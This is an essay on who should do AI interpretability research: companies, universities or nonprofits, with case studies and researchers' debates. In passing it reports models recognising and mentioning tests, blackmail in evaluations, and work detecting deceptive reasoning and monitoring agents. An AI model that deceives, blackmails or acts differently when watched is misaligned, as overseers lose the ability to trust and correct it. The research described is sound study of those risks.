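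Here too the company has the logs, the weights and the training history, but it also has the most to lose from the answer. A developer would rather find that an unusual prompt caused the incident than that its training methods did, and readers of the published account usually can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering 8% in the Sonnet case, but that doesn't show what a company would do with a finding that threatened a release. It is probably best for insiders to do the first investigation of an incident quickly and for outsiders to have enough access to check it.

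The team is also continuing some basic science on how models think and how training in one setting affects behaviour in others. Lindsey wants to predict how a training method will shape a model's alignment, which is a general question, but the answer would be useful to Anthropic. The team now studies a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, whereas the old programme broke models into interpretable components and described how they interact.

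Some of this research is done through Anthropic's fellowship programme and uses open models. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved tool for reading a model's activations. The earlier version estimated how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output, and averaged the estimate over many positions in text, some of which contributed mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each and learns to ignore the clusters that give poor readings. Its public demonstration uses Qwen, an open-weight model.

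In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the earlier version of that tool on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, two subjects that would seem unrelated to a researcher who looked only at the inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

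This supports part of Cammarata's hypothesis with different evidence. The research needed nothing that only a company has. A university group with one good GPU could run an 8-billion-parameter model, and the tool's code is free. Anthropic supplied money, supervision and contact with the people who had invented the tool. Those are advantages, but a funder could provide the money and supervision elsewhere.

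Two of the three companies with large interpretability teams have now moved towards work that produces results sooner. This is weaker evidence against ambitious reverse engineering than it seems, because the two decisions were not independent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on DeepMind's change, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet audit by Lindsey's team as a main example, so each company was partly learning from the other. Both were also responding to models becoming more capable and starting to misbehave in more interesting ways.

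The companies also give different reasons. DeepMind's team said it was disappointed with progress on reverse engineering. Lindsey describes a need for monitors and investigations, which would have drawn researchers away from a long-term programme even if it had been going well. When a company has an incident to explain and a model to release next month, every researcher it leaves on a ten-year problem is one fewer for that urgent work. A university department has no such incidents to explain, so moving researchers off long-term work would make less sense there. Shone and Dunlap published their encouraging results on neurons only ten days before Anthropic announced its new priorities.

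## Case histories from universities, nonprofits and mixed arrangements

Some researchers at universities and nonprofits have worked on one hard problem for years. As with the companies, finished work is easier to find than abandoned work, because a student whose reverse-engineering attempt fails may not publish it.

### David Bau's group at Northeastern University

David Bau's group studies how language models represent what they know. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) lists four of the group's papers. The first, from 2022, located individual facts inside a GPT model and edited them. A 2024 paper looked at how models represent a function, such as turning a word into its opposite. Two papers from 2025 are about how models represent predicates and meanings that don't depend on a particular language.

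To locate a fact, the 2022 team gave the model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completed with "Seattle". They scrambled its representation of "Space Needle" until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. If "Seattle" came back, that place probably helped the model recall the fact. They then changed the parameters there so that the model named a different city. The edit showed that those parameters could control the answer, though the model might also store the fact elsewhere.

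Other researchers have built on this for years. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe a major class of editing methods that, like the 2022 paper, treat certain parameters as look-up tables for facts. They object that several of these methods assume in advance how the model stores its knowledge.

The work needed open weights and fairly little compute. GPT-2 XL, the main model in the 2022 paper, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at four bytes each and fit on one ordinary GPU. Because the weights were open, the team didn't need any company's permission. Members of the group later helped build the National Deep Inference Fabric for work on much larger open models.

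Each of the four papers has a different first author. Doctoral students graduate, but the research has lasted because Bau stayed and kept finding students who wanted to continue it. One of these first authors, Sheridan Feucht, has since published with the startup Goodfire, so a company is already benefiting from the group's training.

Each paper explains how models handle one kind of information, rather than trying to explain a whole model. The case is therefore good evidence that a university group can pursue general questions for at least three years, but little evidence about whether it would keep working on complete reverse engineering, where publishable results may come more slowly. The group also does more practical work, including a 2025 paper on finding the topics that a model has learned to avoid.

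### Very small models at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on explaining what neural networks do. In January 2026 it published a set of unexplained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters and invited others to explain them. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest model its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also put substantial effort into trying to understand a model with 432 parameters, but failed.

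They spent the longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a model reads the list one number at a time and keeps a running record in its neurons. If *h* is the list of neuron values and *x* is the next number, the model updates *h* by

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*Ah*ₜ + *Bxₜ*)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, *A* and *B* are tables of parameters, and *h* starts at zero. After the last number, a third table converts *h* into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the model's answer. With *d* neurons and a list of *n* numbers, there are *d*² + *d* + *nd* parameters. Two neurons and two numbers make 10 parameters, and 16 neurons and ten numbers make 432.

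For lists of two numbers, ARC's researchers built a perfect model by hand. After it reads the list, one neuron holds ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and the other holds ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which always equals *x*₁ − *x*₀, and the second position's score is the negative of that. If the list is (3, 5), the scores are 2 and −2, so the model correctly picks the 3. The trained model works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly unbalanced, and the researchers calculated from them that it makes about one mistake in 13,000 lists.

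ARC calls a prediction like this an explanation. A good explanation should predict a model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as running the model on random lists and counting mistakes, for the same amount of computing. The 432-parameter model is right 95.3% of the time. Running it on *n* random lists gives an estimate with a mean squared error of 0.953 × 0.047 / *n*. With 10,000 lists, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, which an explanation using the same computing would have to match or beat. ARC suggests averaging over many slightly altered copies of the model so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

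ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding. It adds up, in bits, the surprising facts that had to be checked for the explanation or were left unexplained, then compares the total with the amount of optimisation used to select the model. For the 10-parameter model, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough to pass.

In the 432-parameter model, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One of them holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach to work. The researchers also built a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to it. This left them with a partial account of how the trained model does the task, but no prediction of its accuracy that could compete with random testing.

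Running the 432-parameter model on one list takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop is enough and the work mainly requires researchers' time. ARC released the models, so access isn't an obstacle. If comparative advantage depends on where universities lag least, this kind of reverse engineering is one of the best options for them. It also avoids some of the problems with academic rewards, because the challenge has a numerical target and a more rigorous explanation would visibly beat a sloppier one.

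ARC's researchers argue that we practically have to understand these models before we can fully understand language models, which can easily do the same tasks. They also think the field has spent too little effort on fully explaining slightly complex models, compared with partly explaining enormous ones. Partial explanations may still be enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model recognises a test. But the failure to fully explain a model with 432 parameters makes it hard to blame slow progress on a shortage of GPUs.

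Compute may matter more to ARC later. It wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically, because nobody will explain a trillion parameters by hand. In *Returning to ARC*, an essay written after July 2026, its new executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director expects ARC to grow rapidly, and wants to hire someone to automate its research and secure access to models and compute. If the approach fails, the director thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A doctoral thesis normally takes longer than that, so even a theoretical nonprofit may not wait as long for results as a university can.

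### Parameter decomposition and its move to Goodfire

Another nonprofit, Apollo Research, began an ambitious programme and later gave it up. Lee Sharkey, one of its founders, wanted to decompose a model's parameters, which contain the algorithm it has learned, rather than its activations, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) decompose.

*Parameter decomposition* splits each table of parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. Consider this invented table and a way of splitting it:

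| | Effect of the first input number | Effect of the second input number |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole table** | adds (2, 1) to the output | adds (0, 3) to the output |
| **Piece 1** | adds (2, 1) | nothing |
| **Piece 2** | nothing | adds (0, 3) |

For the input (1, 0), the whole table gives (2, 1), and so does piece 1 by itself. Piece 2 isn't needed for that input, so removing it changes nothing. A real table has no obvious pieces, so researchers train a decomposition to meet four conditions:

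- the pieces add up to the original parameters
- each input needs as few pieces as possible
- removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged
- each piece is as simple as possible

If all four conditions hold, there is a good case that the pieces are the mechanisms the model uses. The third condition is the hardest to check, because there are too many combinations of pieces to try them all. The January 2025 version used a form of gradient attribution to estimate which pieces an input needed, then removed all the others together. The June 2025 version tried combinations at random. The 2026 version applies a much tougher test by searching for the combination whose removal most damages the output.

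| Version | Researchers' institutions | What they took apart |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Apollo Research | Toy models |
| June 2025 | Mostly Apollo Research, then Goodfire | Harder toy models |
| Spring 2026 | Goodfire, with three MATS fellows and one independent researcher | A whole language model with 67 million parameters |

The first version, published in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), had to hold many copies of the network in memory and was very sensitive to its settings. In the June 2025 AXRP episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey hoped for a version that could handle larger models within three months to three years. That version came about eleven months later, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). In it, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found pieces of the network with recognisable functions, many of which span several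 attention heads. They also edited some of these pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions, as they had intended.

The evidence that these pieces are the real mechanisms is incomplete. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when the team repeated the decomposition from a different random start, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that variation may be harmless, since several pieces can add up to the same mechanism in different ways. The model is also about 15,000 times smaller than one with a trillion parameters. The developers still think the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about.

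By then the three main researchers had left Apollo Research. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo had complained that most interpretability research followed directions chosen by frontier AI companies, and proposed to become a centre for developing and criticising methods independently. It was looking for a large funder. In the second half of 2024 it had enough money for nine months on average, it paid salaries it called uncompetitive, and its leaders spent a lot of time fundraising.

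In 2025 Apollo decided to concentrate on evaluating models' behaviour. Sharkey said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that everyone agreed with the decision, but that it left his team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq moved to Goodfire and took the research with them. Sharkey agreed with the interviewer that the $50 million Goodfire had raised must have helped. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

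Apollo was founded in mid-2023, so its interpretability programme lasted about two years. By Sharkey's account, Apollo ended it as a choice about priorities, at a time when its evaluations were getting a lot of attention, so money may not have been the main reason. But an organisation with enough money for nine months can't credibly promise anyone five years of freedom, and it has good reason to drop whichever project is furthest from a result. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar commitment problem in companies.

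In January 2026 Apollo moved from the nonprofit model to become a public benefit corporation, took money from investors and set up a team to build products that monitor AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It still expects philanthropists to fund some of its research.

The research continued after leaving the nonprofit because the researchers could move together to somewhere with more money. Apollo's original aim of keeping the programme independent of the frontier companies has fared less well. Goodfire is outside those companies for now, but OpenAI's leaders have talked with it about buying it, which would put the programme inside one of them.

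Other nonprofits may be better at keeping people. Transluce says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff and wins, but it makes this claim on a fundraising page and doesn't say how often it loses. Nonprofits can also attract large sums for some purposes. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for open AI models and the computing behind them (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). The award will help outsiders who need models to study, but it doesn't fund researchers to spend five years explaining one model.

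### A MATS project on cheaper decomposition

Some outsiders can learn from a company's experts without joining the company. MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, pairs each of them with an experienced mentor. Sharkey and Bushnaq mentor in the programme and usually offer one to two hours of individual meetings a week. Three MATS fellows worked on the 2026 decomposition of a whole language model. Nathan Hu improved the training method in several ways, Bart Bussmann ran the comparisons with rival methods, and Michael Ivanitskiy developed a way to group small pieces into larger ones.

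At MATS, Antoine Vigouroux looked for a way to decompose only the parts of a model that handle a chosen kind of text, because decomposing a whole model takes a great deal of compute. Vigouroux wrote up the project with Sharkey.

Training a decomposition only on the chosen text doesn't work. The pieces explain that text, but nothing constrains what they do on other text, so removing one can damage the model's behaviour there. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore trained on two streams of text at once. On the chosen text, the decomposition has to reproduce the model's output using only a few simple pieces. On ordinary text, it can also use a catch-all piece containing the rest of the original parameters. Mechanisms that the chosen text never uses end up in the catch-all and don't have to be decomposed.

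They tested this on the same 67-million-parameter model, focusing on CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They matched the accuracy of the full decomposition with about 7% of the compute, and found 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 in the full version. A model made of only those pieces still predicted CSS much as the original did. It mostly failed on English and other programming languages, often repeating a single word.

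Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried a larger, 12-layer model, where the chosen text was just two common Python phrases, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model normally completes these with "np" and "pd". They found pieces specific to each phrase and swapped the directions those pieces write to. The model then gave "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, with almost no change on other text. This is better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because training had not rewarded pieces for surviving a swap. However, they tried the swap on only two pairs of pieces, and short memorised phrases are an easy target. The CSS decomposition may also have missed some backup mechanisms, which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model.

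The project's paper appeared in July 2026, about two months after the full method became public. MATS paid for the project, Goodfire's researchers supplied the method and experience, and Braun trained the 12-layer model. Vigouroux didn't need a frontier model, and the resulting method should help both Goodfire and other groups with little compute. Outsiders have a stronger reason than a well-funded company to look for methods that need less compute.

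Mentoring also has a drawback for the field, because fellows usually work on their mentor's ideas. Every version of parameter decomposition described here has Sharkey as an author. If most mentors come from a few companies, mentoring could increase the dependence on company research that Apollo complained about. Goodfire's fellowship matches each fellow with a senior researcher at the company, and Anthropic's works similarly.

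Funders can support outsiders without going through a company. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that the field makes too little use of academics, and that companies have weak incentives to pay for basic safety science. It also offers academics and nonprofits a competition in which blue teams use interpretability tools to detect deceptive reasoning that red teams have prepared. The blue teams aren't told what kind of deception to look for. The competition could give outsiders quick feedback on whether a tool works. Google DeepMind's team lacked such feedback during its first months of work on SAEs.

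### Partial insiders

A mentor can teach an outsider a method but usually can't provide access to a frontier model. A non-employee with some of an employee's access is sometimes called a *partial insider*. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the July breach at OpenAI were partial insiders for six days, and Transluce's staff have partial-insider access for six weeks.

One argument for more mixed arrangements is that an AI company could give outside researchers some of the things that usually come with a job there without the others. Employees may be able to use the model's weights, training data, incident reports, internal software and large amounts of compute. They may know what the company plans to train next and have some influence over the decision. They may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, own shares in the company and have friends there whom they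 don't want to embarrass. The company could give an outside researcher the activations from a test without giving them shares or a say in the release.

When choosing projects, an outside group should consider studies it could do with material from a company. For example, to study how deception develops during training, researchers need a set of checkpoints and a record of the training data, and they could ask a company for both. A sensible way to start is to get a result on an open-weight model and then ask a company to help repeat it on a closed one. The company risks little by agreeing, and both sides find out whether they can work together. Groups that are known for one narrow subject, and that already have good security and a proper legal structure, will probably find it easier to get a company to agree.

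Giving outside researchers access to a model's weights increases the risk of a leak. A company can reduce that risk by running their experiments for them without handing over the weights. Companies also have some experience in granting partial access, since they already limit which employees can see what.

The worry about independence is harder to answer. A partial insider has no salary or shares to lose but may want to be invited back. Supporters of the idea think outsiders overestimate how much they lose by criticizing a company publicly. That is a guess about how companies behave, and it may be wrong for a company facing a lawsuit or about to release a model. Researchers can partly protect themselves by securing a written right to publish before they start, and funding that continues if their access ends.

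A six-week visit may be long enough to check a company's account of an incident or test a monitor, but it is too short to reverse-engineer much. Apollo Research, which has become one of OpenAI's assessors, has argued since October 2026 that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access. For ambitious work, a one-time release of older checkpoints and training records may be more useful, since a university group could study them for years without asking the company for anything else.

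## What researchers argue about who should do what

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to divide the work, and where they work doesn't reliably predict which side they take. A professor and an OpenAI researcher both defend the search for deep understanding, while a Google DeepMind team and a mostly academic group want researchers to prove that their work is useful.

### Amodei's invitation to universities

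In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that universities should do much more of this work. He calls interpretability "a natural fit" for academic and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and because many parts of it don't need huge computers. He particularly wants neuroscientists to join, since it is much easier to collect data on artificial neurons than on biological ones.

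The claim about compute is true of some of the work. ARC's unexplained 432-parameter model, for example, runs on a laptop. But Barez and colleagues point out that training cross-layer transcoders, the tools behind Anthropic's circuit tracing, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Training that took 3,000 GPU-hours would occupy a typical academic's four GPUs for a month. A university group can do what Amodei suggests if it chooses its methods carefully, but it can't simply copy the methods a company uses.

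Someone can be able to do a job without having a comparative advantage in it. Amodei doesn't say which work companies should leave to universities, and he urges other companies to invest more too. He also has something to gain, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision, and he ends his appeal to academics by mentioning jobs on Anthropic's team. If more academics publish methods that anyone can use, Anthropic gets them for free, but the benefit to everyone else is still a good reason to take his advice.

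On Amodei's timetable, the slow work that suits universities best may arrive too late. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing models within 5 to 10 years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. A student who began a five-year doctorate when his essay came out would finish in 2030. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive than he feared, there is less reason for anyone to hurry.

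In a footnote, Amodei reports "substantial cultural resistance" to interpretability in academia. He had heard that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext, though he adds "if true". One rejected workshop is weak evidence of resistance. ICML hosted a different interpretability workshop that same year, and NeurIPS, another leading conference, hosted one on mechanistic interpretability in December.

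Academics do report some hostility, though. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts, who is at Stanford, writes that colleagues' responses range from scepticism to dismissal. A participant in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts on AI safety and ethics, suspected that the safety community in turn looks down on academia because it believes academics produced little of the good research. If both are right, some researchers may be choosing to work where they feel welcome, which may not be where they'd be most useful.

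### DeepMind's advice to the marginal researcher

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that, given what everyone else is already doing, the next researcher choosing what to work on is more likely to have an impact by testing ideas on safety-relevant proxy tasks with modern models than by reverse engineering. They think this holds in both industry and academia, but they don't want reverse engineering to stop.

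Whether this advice is right depends on how researchers currently divide their time, which Nanda and colleagues admit is hard to judge. In December 2025 they had the impression that most of the field preferred curiosity-driven basic science, but they were less sure that too many people were working on reverse engineering itself. Anthropic's team has since also moved towards work that should be useful sooner, so even if the advice was correct then, it could be wrong for someone choosing a project now.

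In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues discuss whether the approach applies to people outside the big AI companies. They acknowledge that their access to frontier models, training data and compute affects which projects they pick, but say they mostly left those advantages out of their general advice. They expect that advice to apply broadly, and note that people outside AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for something similar. The table does take access to models, data and compute into account.

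| Advice | For someone outside an AI company |
|---|---|
| Try cheap methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing | Carries over, and saves compute that outsiders are short of |
| Study modern models that misbehave in interesting ways | Carries over for open-weight models, but not for most incidents inside a company |
| Be among the first to investigate a new behaviour | Harder, because company staff see a model before its release |
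| Read transcripts of a frontier model's training | Rarely possible without the company's help |
| Look for signs of success within two weeks | Needs a longer limit if experiments run slowly |

The time limit is the easiest to adjust. A university group that followed the two-week rule literally would abandon a project before its four A100s had finished training a billion-parameter model. Nanda and colleagues say the right length varies with the project.

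Outsiders have done good pragmatic work on open models. In a project at the MATS training programme, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When given the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well by itself. Venhoff and Arcuschin then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests training had partly taught the model when to use skills it already had. The project needed no company data, though members of the DeepMind team supervised it.

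The advice on what to study suits outsiders less well. Nanda and colleagues recommend exploring settings that resemble future systems, and they exclude toy models, tiny language models and most model organisms because the findings may not generalise. But outsiders have the best material for small models such as Pythia, whose training they can follow from checkpoint to checkpoint. A researcher studying how a mechanism forms may learn more from a small model, even if they then have to check the result on a bigger one. Nanda and colleagues accept that such projects can be great but hold them to a higher standard.

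Nanda and colleagues also think that Lindsey's team at Anthropic can safely follow its curiosity for longer than most people, because its early access to new models and their training records gives it a good chance of discovering something by accident. They doubt that many of their readers have the same advantage. This nearly reverses the economic argument, in which university scientists have the freedom and company scientists follow directions.

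An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose two weeks of open-ended exploration has a 20% chance of producing a worthwhile finding at a company with fresh material, and a 5% chance at a university working with material others have already searched. The average wait is then ten weeks at the company and forty at the university, so access makes exploration four times as productive. But a professor can often wait forty weeks, while a company team with a model to release next month may not have ten weeks to explore.

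### Whether complete understanding is a reasonable goal

Gao, at OpenAI, thinks ambitious work is more likely to hold up when future models look different, and disputes that it lacks feedback. Gao points out that companies have made rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence by improving scores on imperfect tests, even though it has no more of a watertight definition than full understanding does. Barez and colleagues describe two of the measures Gao has in mind: whether a written description of a feature lets someone predict when the feature will be active, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it supposedly explains.

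These tests vary in strictness. To check whether the quotation-mark circuit in OpenAI's sparse models is sufficient, researchers replace the activations everywhere else in the model with averages. If they average only over programs containing strings, the rest of the model still carries the information that the text is a program, which may help the circuit. Averaging over all the training text, as Gao's team does, removes that help. This is stricter than the test in the best-known earlier work but weaker than full *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

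A circuit can look excellent on the loosest test and poor on a harder one, which creates the incentive problem Gao complains about. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour, which would mostly be up to conference reviewers and hiring committees. Until they change, an unimpressive score is less of a risk for a salaried researcher at OpenAI than for a student who needs papers to get a job.

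A deeper objection is that no one can reach the goal, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even if the person answers only one question at a time, with as long as they like for each, a perfect answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which would require knowing the whole model. Strong evidence might be enough without proof, but it is also hard to get, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, and some components work against others.

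Gao concedes that full understanding may not be possible but thinks the attempt is worthwhile because success would be very valuable. Some supporters of ambitious work would judge it by where it could lead in ten years, with a lot of help from AI, rather than by how limited it looks today. They also worry that a capable model could hide its reasoning so well that reading its outputs would reveal nothing. Potts is more optimistic about the task itself, arguing that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

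Attempts to explain small networks have had mixed results. Barez and colleagues describe three such attempts on networks trained on *group operations*, which are simple rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock face. A 2023 paper proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 another team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat even a careful explanation as only the best one so far.

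This should discourage anyone hoping for a certificate that a model is safe. But the explanations did improve, because other teams re-examined finished work on networks small enough for almost any university to study. Each of those teams also had a new theory to publish, so this isn't evidence that academics will check results when they have no new theory to offer.

### Curiosity and usefulness

Bau, at Northeastern, replied to Nanda's team that interpretability researchers should study questions such as what it means to think, even if the answers have no practical use. Bau's example is the telescope. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, which Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in 1608. The next year Galileo, a professor of mathematics, built his own and improved the magnification from three times to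 twenty. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he used it to show them distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

A reader named Davi objected that this made Galileo's curiosity sound idle. Galileo had been working for years on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help settle them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph.

The correction narrows the disagreement. Nanda and colleagues also want curiosity to start from a well-chosen question, and they would let a researcher explore for a while before asking for evidence. They differ from Bau mainly on what makes a question good. They think answering it has to help advanced AI turn out well, whereas Bau thinks learning what thought is would be worthwhile for its own sake.

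The Galileo analogy rests on a single famous success, and professors who pointed an instrument somewhere odd and saw nothing are rarely remembered. It does suggest that curiosity-driven research can depend on practical work, since Galileo used commercial glass and the Senate rewarded him for the telescope's use in spotting ships. A university group depends on practical work in much the same way when it studies an open-weight model with a company's free tools.

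Bau thinks the most important interpretability research, ahead of pure science, would help people learn things that AI has discovered, such as chess ideas that no human had thought of. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This work is neither complete reverse engineering nor a safety tool, so an argument about how to split effort between those two can easily leave it out.

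Orgad and colleagues mostly work at universities (one is at Google DeepMind, and another is also at a startup), but they agree with Nanda's team on the need for practical tests. They want the field to judge research by its *actionability*, meaning whether its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they wouldn't have made otherwise. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionability, at least one reviewer said the paper wasn't actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones like prompting and retraining, because those often work better.

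They accept Bau's point that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will be useful, and they don't require every project to have an immediate application. One of their examples supports him. A 2021 study suggested that certain layers of a language model work like a look-up table. It recommended no particular action, but later researchers used the idea to build methods for editing a model's facts. According to Barez and colleagues, early editing methods substantially damaged models' other abilities, and recent ones have largely reduced the damage. It took several teams several years to produce these benefits. A reviewer who wanted a working application in 2021 would have rejected the study, though it might have passed Nanda's minimum test, which requires only a successful prediction.

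Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He is suspicious of choosing projects by asking how they will have an impact, whether the researchers have a comparative advantage in them, and whether they will pay off within ten years. He expects such questions to steer people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them.

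Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They say that basic science might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, that members of their team disagree about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should pursue it. But they expect too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whom Nanda and colleagues thank for influencing their views, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. To clarify what he wanted more of, Ngo then distinguished work that mainly persuades politicians, engineering that makes models safer, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at the science, and thought pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering but may drift towards persuasion. For instance, a project to stop models behaving differently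 in tests could end up mostly producing evidence for politicians and company leaders.

Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks of success as an S-shaped curve, for example

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

where *p* is the probability that things go well and *x* measures how well prepared the world is. At *x* = 0 the probability is 50%, and a small improvement of 0.2 in *x* raises it to 55%. At *x* = −4 it is 1.8%, and the same improvement raises it only to 2.2%. Someone who thinks the situation is close to hopeless may reasonably want a breakthrough and nothing less. Someone who thinks the odds are nearer even should expect ordinary engineering to help a lot.

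This works only if the engineering raises *x*. Ngo isn't confident that it does and would rather not rely on luck. Shah accepts that any group in AI safety has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but expects the total effect to be clearly good. Neither had data that could settle this.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit, Nanda's main example of pragmatic work, gives Ngo some support. According to Nanda and colleagues, the audit began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely. A team that cared only about the obvious target, fewer mentions of tests, might have stopped there. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful for finding one. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders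 supports the opposite view, since the team learned little until it tried them on practical tasks.

Ngo's objection is also weaker when applied to institutions than to individuals. A funder can conclude that universities have an advantage in slow, uncertain work and give them long grants without asking each professor to predict what a project will achieve. The damage Ngo fears comes when funders make such predictions a condition of the grant.

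### Commercial pressure, publication pressure and funders

Companies publish selectively and often have money at stake in what their researchers find. One participant in *Studying People to Study AI* complained that much of the evidence about AI models comes from companies with a business reason to make those models look robust. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), which is about research on harmful content and behaviour online, describes how technology companies pay researchers more for work that furthers the company's aims and generally don't reward contributions to a discipline. It allows for exceptions, such as Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge. Interpretability teams may be exceptions too, since companies have published a good deal of general research and some embarrassing results.

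Companies and investors can also misuse honest research. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. The firm was using this claim to argue against safety rules, but it was false. Researchers had made some progress but were nowhere near explaining a whole language model. Academics who have never worked for a company can also support such arguments by exaggerating in a paper's introduction.

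Universities have their own bias, toward new methods. Orgad and colleagues say that a conference may accept an interpretability paper purely because its method is new, while reviewers dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". An academic has a strong interest in a new method appearing to work, even if they may not care whether a company's model looks safe. This matters because deep learning methods often fail when someone else tries them. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) recalls a study in which his team reimplemented many proposed improvements to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and found that most no longer helped.

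Raffel works at the University of Toronto and wrote the essay to reassure academics whose colleagues in industry had told them their research was irrelevant. He points out that most people who use machine learning work at a fairly small scale, so a method that helps only at that scale still helps a lot of people. He mainly objects to the idea that academics should try to help industry. In much of its research, his group deliberately avoids being useful to companies. One programme aims to let scattered communities build powerful models together, and his recent work on the risks of AI often conflicts with companies' interests.

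Raffel's argument makes a good case for universities as critics. No company will pay for a thorough attempt to show that its preferred monitoring tool doesn't work, unless it wants to fix the tool. The argument applies less well to inventing tools. An academic's better method for detecting deception in frontier models will protect people only if the companies running those models adopt it. Raffel doesn't object to academics who want to help industry, but he suggests they consider whether they could do it better from inside a company.

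*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that universities should, in principle, take on questions that are too speculative or too long-term for shareholders. It adds that they may struggle to do so because they have less funding than companies. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

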